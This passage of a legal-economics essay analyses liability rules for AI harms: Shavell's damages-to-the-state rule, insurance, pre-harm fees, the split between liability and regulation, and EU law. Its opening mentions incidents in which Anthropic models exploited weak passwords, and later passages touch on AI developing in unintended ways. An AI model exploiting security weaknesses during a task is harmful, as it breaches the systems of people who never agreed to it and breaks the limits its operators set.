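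In most of the AI harms that lawyers discuss, only the injurer's precautions affect the risk. In the Anthropic incidents, the victims' precautions mattered too, because the models exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords. Full compensation might make victims careless about passwords, but courts could refuse damages to those whose security was unreasonably weak. If damages went to the state, victims would bear their own losses and so have the same incentive to take care, without courts having to judge their security. This advantage is modest, and victims would lose their reason to sue.

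Making the developer pay the state can even discourage worthwhile use when the victim is the developer's own customer. Suppose each answer from a medical chatbot causes expected harm of 3 to the user who asked for it. If the developer owes the state 3 and adds it to the price, the user bears 6 in total, 3 through the price and 3 in uncompensated harm. A user who values the answer at 5 will do without it, although the expected harm is only 3. Shavell excludes joint decisions like this one, in which the customer and the developer deal with each other through the price. For vehicles, he avoids the problem by making manufacturers pay the state only for harm to other people's vehicles. An AI version of the rule would need the same limit, at least where users understand the risks.

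Collisions between AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, fit the model best. Suppose two companies use agents to manage their orders, and the agents interact in a way that corrupts both companies' records, costing each $25,000. The number of tasks a company delegates corresponds to mileage. If each company were strictly liable to the other, their payments would cancel out, just as they do for A and B. There is little existing law to use instead, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) calls the lack of established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents an open challenge.

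Even here, the companies may not be strangers. If their agents trade under a contract, the contract can divide the losses. If one developer supplies both agents, it may already consider both losses when it decides how safe to make them. Charging each side for the whole harm would then reduce activity too much. The two companies could also save $50,000 by not reporting the accident, and a liable developer would have the same reason not to report it. Strict liability to the state is therefore best suited to collisions between agents of unrelated companies, on a system whose operator keeps records and owes nothing when an accident is discovered.

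### Leaving victims to their own insurance

An obvious objection to Shavell's rule is that victims get nothing from whoever harmed them. He replies that people can insure themselves against injury and property damage, and that insurance compensates them more cheaply than lawsuits do.

*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld 2026) supports part of this reply. A company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' health insurance already covers, and customers pay for the duplication through higher prices. Making AI companies strictly liable to victims would greatly increase this duplication. Geistfeld concludes that people could be worse off even if the rule made AI safer, because the extra safety might be worth less than the extra insurance costs. Strict liability to the state would avoid paying for the same injury twice. It would still raise prices, but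 the public would receive the damages.

However, victims' insurance can undo the rule's intended incentives. Logue points out in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that consumers' health and disability insurers do not adjust premiums for exposure to AI products. Suppose A's insurer covers his whole loss in an accident and charges the same premium however far he travels. Another 1,000 miles then cost him only the $375 he expects to pay the state, the same amount they would cost him under ordinary strict liability, so paying the state no longer has any advantage. Shavell expects liability insurance premiums to reflect mileage and safety, but his result also requires people to bear their own losses or insure them at premiums that vary with the risk. Insurers could plausibly track a vehicle's mileage, but it is harder to imagine a health insurer tracking how often someone asks a chatbot for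 medical advice.

Insurance is also expensive. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, reports that insurers often charge 30 to 40 per cent on top of expected claims, and finds that victims' limited access to affordable cover is a reason for higher damages under strict liability. Some people have no cover at all, and ordinary policies may not pay for harms such as a false accusation generated by AI. The market may improve. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect policies specifically for AI losses to develop as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

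In *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner considers the proposal to pay damages to the state too "outlandish" for lawmakers, but he is more interested in whether it is right in theory. He observes that if efficiency requires leaving victims uncompensated, liability law has been developing in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years. He asks whether damages must go to the state instead of to victims, or even be thrown away.

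In Shavell's model, damages should go to the state. For each traveller to face the accident's full loss of *2h*, the two must bear *4h* between them. The accident itself destroys only *2h*, so they must pay the other *2h* to someone outside it. Throwing that money away would give the travellers the same incentives, but the state can use it to lower taxes. Liability law's two-thousand-year practice of compensating victims is still defensible, because most accidents have distinct injurers and victims, and because victims who expect compensation reveal accidents that might otherwise go unnoticed.

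Wagner suggests that public fines might be more realistic than damages paid to the state. The government could also correct A's mileage with a tax of $312.50 per 1,000 miles, while fault-based liability to victims keeps vehicles safe. But it would have to estimate the risk of each mile in advance, whereas damages depend only on the accidents that happen.

### Other ways to separate payment from compensation

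Similar proposals predate Shavell's. He credits the economist William Vickrey with arguing in 1968 that each driver in an accident should bear the entire harm. Finsinger and Pauly (1990) proposed a "double liability" rule, under which nobody is compensated and each party pays a fine equal to the other's loss. For a two-vehicle collision, this is the same as strict liability to the state. They also studied accidents with more than two parties, which could matter for AI agents. If the owners of five agents each lost $25,000 in one failure, each would have to pay the state $100,000 on top of their own loss to face the full social cost of $125,000, and the state would collect $500,000.

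Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, separated what the defendant pays from what the plaintiff receives for a different reason, to save on lawsuits. In their model, the defendant's payment should be as high as possible. The plaintiff's award can then be lower, so fewer victims sue, but injurers remain just as careful because each lawsuit costs them more. Choi and Sanchirico (2002), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, reached a different conclusion after examining how the stakes affect the effort the parties put into litigation. For AI, decoupling can let victims keep enough of the damages to make reporting worthwhile, but any compensation weakens their own incentives, which Shavell's rule preserves by paying them nothing.

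Some American states already divide punitive damages in this way. Their split-recovery laws, which Sharkey discusses in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, take a share of the award from the plaintiff. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* argues that damages meant as retribution belong to the plaintiff, while those meant purely to deter are a windfall that the state may redirect. On that view, the state could take much of the $20 million that each victim would receive in Weil's example of punitive damages for a near miss. It should leave victims some of the money, because Weil's proposal needs them to sue.

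Charging developers before any accident would avoid the need for lawsuits. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers of large AI models pay a risk-based fee for each training run to a government programme that insures against AI catastrophes. The revenue could help fund safety research. Trout says the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, so it resembles Shavell's payments to the state, except that developers would pay it before any harm occurs.

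The timing of the fee solves the judgment-proof problem in Ramakrishnan's example of a developer that has $5 billion and might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. If the fee equalled the expected harm, the developer would pay $1 billion with the advanced safety regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The comprehensive regime costs $150 million more but would save $800 million in fees, so the developer would adopt it. Neither strict liability nor negligence would lead it to do so.

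This approach depends on whether the government can estimate the risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for a respondent who expects most others to be honest. Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests making independent experts the large majority of respondents and ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. He also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training. A fee based on that alone would repeat a fault Trout finds in American insurance for nuclear power, where fees depended on a plant's maximum output and gave operators no reason to run it more safely.

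Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, find similar measurement problems with AI taxes in general, and warn that different harms call for different taxes. A tax on computing power, for example, would charge a careful developer and a careless one the same amount if they trained models of the same size. Under damages paid to the state, the careless developer would pay more whenever it caused more harm, provided that the state found out about the harm and the developer could pay.

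## Dividing the work between liability and safety regulation

Safety regulation, like a fee on training runs, takes effect before any harm occurs. It controls precautions directly through required tests, standards or licences, whereas liability leaves precautions to the injurer and makes it pay for harm afterwards. In 1984 Shavell found that the better method depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

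### Four questions about a risky activity

Liability works better than regulation when the injurer knows more about the risk than a public authority would, because it leaves the injurer to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. In the working paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives the example of a man cutting down a tree in his backyard. A regulator could know little about the danger to his neighbour's garage. But an authority may know more than the injurer when judging the risk takes medical or ecological expertise.

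Liability deters too little when the injurer cannot pay for the harm, while a safety standard applies regardless of the injurer's wealth. Shavell's examples of harms that can exceed a company's assets include hotel fires and dam collapses.

Regulation is also favoured where victims may not sue, because the harm is spread thinly among them, appears only after many years, or can't be traced to its source. A patient with lung cancer, for example, may never learn whether the cause was a workplace, medical X-rays or neither.

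Liability costs less to run than safety regulation, because courts become involved only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must check everyone. If proper care prevented all accidents, a liability system that induced such care would cost nothing to run.

Shavell finds that the law's division of work between liability and regulation fits these answers, though he calls the fit very approximate and acknowledges that interest groups also shape the law. The law leaves ordinary accidents mostly to liability and regulates many health and environmental risks.

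### Using both together

The companion model shows why a society might want both. A party spends *x* on care and has a probability *p(x)* of causing harm *h*, which differs between parties and which only the party itself knows. It has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*. Under liability alone, it minimizes

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*.

A party facing only liability takes too little care if its chance of being sued, *q*, is below 1 or if the harm it could cause, *h*, exceeds its assets, *y*. But more dangerous parties still take more care, up to the point where the harm equals their assets. A regulator who knows only the distribution of *h* must set one standard for everyone. The best such standard suits a party of average dangerousness, so it requires too much care from safer parties and too little from more dangerous ones.

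When a society uses both liability and regulation, each party takes the care the standard requires or the care liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because liability will lead the more dangerous parties to exceed it. Liability adds nothing if it is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, and there is no need for regulation if every injurer can pay and expects to be sued.

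In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000 and *p(x) = e<sup>−x/10</sup>*. The best standard without liability requires $86.12 of care.

| Assets | Chance of being sued | Best standard alongside liability | Parties whose care the standard raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those with potential harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those with potential harm below about $31,000 |
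| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

If society had to choose one method, liability would be better in the top row and regulation in the bottom row.

The standard raises the care of the least dangerous parties first because all parties in Shavell's model have the same assets. AI developers' assets differ, however. In Ramakrishnan's catastrophe example, strict liability would lead a developer with $5 billion to choose the basic safety regime and one with $40 billion to choose the comprehensive regime. A rule requiring the comprehensive regime would therefore change only the poorer developer's behaviour.

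Such a rule would correct the poorer developer's care level but not its activity level. The developer would spend $200 million on safety and expect to pay another $5 million in liability, although its release costs society $400 million in total. If the release is worth $300 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else, the developer will go ahead and leave society $100 million worse off. Preventing that would take a further measure, such as a licence the regulator could refuse.

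### What developers know, and what they choose to find out

In *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023), Sarel applied Shavell's questions to OpenAI's chatbot. He thinks developers probably know more than regulators, particularly about the precautions available for their own systems and what those would cost. This favours liability, as does the fact that the technology changes faster than rules do.

This advantage is central to a dispute about whether liability or regulation should lead. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would choose regulation if they had to pick one, and see liability as a supplement. Weil would make liability the main instrument. He expects regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax. He also argues that regulation is good at making companies adopt established precautions but poor at making them look for new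 ones. Strict liability rewards the search for new precautions, which matters a great deal because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

However, a developer that knows more than a regulator can still misjudge the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that most underestimate the danger, a pattern economists call the winner's curse. Suppose five developers could each release a similar model that would be worth $80 million to its developer and cause expected harm of $100 million. The developers estimate the harm at $60 million, $80 million, $100 million, $120 million and $140 million. Their average estimate is correct, but under strict liability the developer with the lowest estimate still releases its model. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which would require a second company, probably a more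 cautious one, to accept the risk.

Shavell extends his model to risks that parties misjudge but a regulator understands. In the example with assets of $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, he supposes that only the regulator knows the size of part of the harm. That part may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and parties act on the average, $10,000. The best standard alongside liability is then zero, $70 or $81 respectively. No standard is needed when that part is $0, because the parties overestimate the danger and already take enough care.

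Shavell argues that a regulator can't always just tell the parties what it knows, because some information is too complex or technical to convey easily. Sarel sees no reason to expect that difficulty with AI developers. Secrecy might be a better reason to regulate rather than share information, since a government may know more than developers about foreign hackers but be unwilling to reveal it. Weil accepts that some security rules and direct government help may be needed against hacking by states.

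A more basic difficulty is that developers' knowledge depends partly on the liability rule. Much of what anyone knows about a new model's dangers comes from tests that its developer chose to run. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing these dangers. Under negligence, for example, a record that a developer knew about a risk may later help a victim prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan also argues that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve this problem.

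The size of this effect depends on the liability rule and on how easily victims can trace the harm. Suppose, for example, that a test costs $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a flaw. The flaw would cause $100 million of harm if left unfixed and would cost $20 million to fix. Testing and any repair would then cost $3 million on average and prevent $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm runs the test. Under negligence, the developer skips the test if courts would excuse it for not knowing about the flaw.

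But strict liability also fails in this example if victims can trace the harm less than 30 per cent of the time, because the developer can then expect to pay less than $3 million in damages if it skips the test. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses could give developers another reason not to investigate. If a developer's own study put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, plaintiffs could use that figure to calculate the award.

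Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, treat such work as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to check that developers investigate properly. Weil's objection that regulators know too little applies less to required testing than to other regulation. In the example, the regulator needs to know only that the test is worth its cost, not whether the model has a flaw.

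Lawsuits also bring information to light. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have a reason to investigate a company's decisions, and cites evidence that private litigation has helped start car recalls. In the suit over Adam Raine's suicide, his family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Liability may therefore lead developers to record less while exposing more of what they do record, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

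### Harms that lawsuits miss

Sarel's main example is a lawyer who relies on ChatGPT for a brief about a stolen iPhone. The chatbot wrongly suggests that American and European law protect honest buyers of stolen goods similarly, and the lawyer's client suffers. A company like OpenAI could easily pay for that mistake, so Sarel concludes that ability to pay favours liability when the developer has enough resources.

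Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, reaches the opposite conclusion for AI that develops in ways its designers did not intend. Those responsible may be unable to pay for the harm, which would weaken liability as a deterrent and as a source of compensation. Kovac therefore favours safety regulation, and would fit AI into existing legal categories instead of making it a legal person. The two conclusions are compatible because an AI catastrophe would do far more harm than a mistaken legal brief.

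Kovac explains where liability fails more clearly than what a regulator should require. Regulators, too, may not foresee a hazard that designers have not imagined. General precautions, such as isolating a model during tests or monitoring what it does, require less foresight than a rule against a specific danger. In Chen and Hua's model of extreme risks, liability also leaves a gap that higher damages cannot fully close.

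Sarel argues that the chance of escaping suit favours regulation. The lawyer, not OpenAI, directly harmed the client, so a court might find that OpenAI owed the client no duty of care. False information can also spread to many people, and later changes to a model can make it hard to show how an earlier version behaved. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Other harms, such as election interference, may not be the kind for which courts award damages.

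Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with these last harms. Another of his examples is Meta releasing a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up. OpenAI might respond by moving faster and taking less care, and then release a system that causes harm. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm, so Weil suggests that open releases may need some direct regulation.

Sarel thinks administrative costs favour liability. A developer facing strict rules might move its servers abroad, and each country has a reason to let others do the regulating. But a court's judgment may also be hard to enforce in another country. Shavell's point about cost is also much weaker when only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, because inspecting them all would cost little compared with a catastrophe.

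Sarel counts three of the four questions as favouring liability for ChatGPT, but the questions should not be weighted equally. In Shavell's model, regulation is better than liability if the parties' assets or their chance of being sued is low enough, no matter how much more they know than the regulator.

### Should compliance protect a developer from lawsuits?

The gains from using both liability and regulation depend on how the law connects them. Sarel warns that if compliance with regulation protects a company from liability, the company has a reason to do only what the rules require, even if it could cheaply do more. If breaking a rule automatically leads to liability, a company that finds compliance unusually expensive may comply even when this isn't worthwhile for society. A regulator might also relax because it expects lawsuits to deter carelessness.

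Shavell's model supports the usual legal principle that complying with a safety standard does not prevent a victim from suing. The standard can be low because liability leads more dangerous parties to exceed it. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) supports an exception because courts make mistakes, and the resulting uncertainty discourages companies from worthwhile activities. If an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, meeting a safety standard should sometimes reduce or remove the company's liability.

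That argument fits Ramakrishnan's concern about AI benefits that developers don't capture. But its value depends on how good the standard is. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that protecting compliant developers from liability would discourage further improvements while knowledge of AI safety is still immature. Reducing liability only partially would preserve some incentive to go beyond the rules.

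### The European Union's combination

The European Union has considered strict liability, easier fault-based claims, product liability and direct regulation for AI. Sarel and Kovac explicitly apply Shavell's 1984 article, but the link between his questions and the EU's measures is inferred from what the measures do.

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The insurance would have addressed operators' inability to pay, but the proposal also capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury. For harms above the cap, this weakens deterrence just as limited assets do. An operator that could cause €20 million in injuries would consider only €2 million of that harm when deciding how careful to be.

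The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would still have required victims to establish fault. But it would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that the fault caused the AI system's output. These measures mainly addressed the risk that injurers would escape liability because victims could not prove their claims. Sarel objected that linking liability to regulatory duties could lead companies to comply too much merely to avoid lawsuits. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and completed the withdrawal later that year.

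The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Like the abandoned proposal, the directive makes liability harder to escape. It excludes purely financial losses and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

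Lawyers often call liability under the directive strict because the victim need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the victim must still show that the product was defective, with the help of a presumption where one applies, so the liability is not strict in Shavell's sense. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can also generally avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

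The difference affects activity levels because, if a court considers a carefully made product safe enough, its manufacturer pays for none of the harm that remains. In the earlier five-run example, the manufacturer would therefore make four runs, as under negligence, instead of two. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that American product liability also mixes stricter and more negligence-like standards. Its strictest part covers manufacturing defects, which make one item differ from the intended design. According to Ramakrishnan, an AI model's dangerous behaviour probably does not count as a manufacturing defect, because such flaws normally affect the whole product line.

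The AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, applies before harm occurs. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties address harms that developers could not pay for or that victims would not trace to them. They also require some of the investigation that liability may discourage. The Act makes use of developers' greater knowledge by leaving them considerable room to decide how to reduce the risks, but the Commission must still judge whether they have done enough.

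Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer before anyone is harmed, but the maximum fine may be too low to deter. Under strict liability, the developer with $5 billion in Ramakrishnan's example saves $145 million by choosing the basic safety regime over the comprehensive one. Even if the Commission were certain to impose the maximum, a fine of 3 per cent would cancel that saving only if the developer's turnover were at least about $4.8 billion. If the chance of a fine were one in two, the turnover would have to be twice as high. For a smaller developer, the Commission's power to keep an unsafe model off the EU market would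 matter more than the fine.
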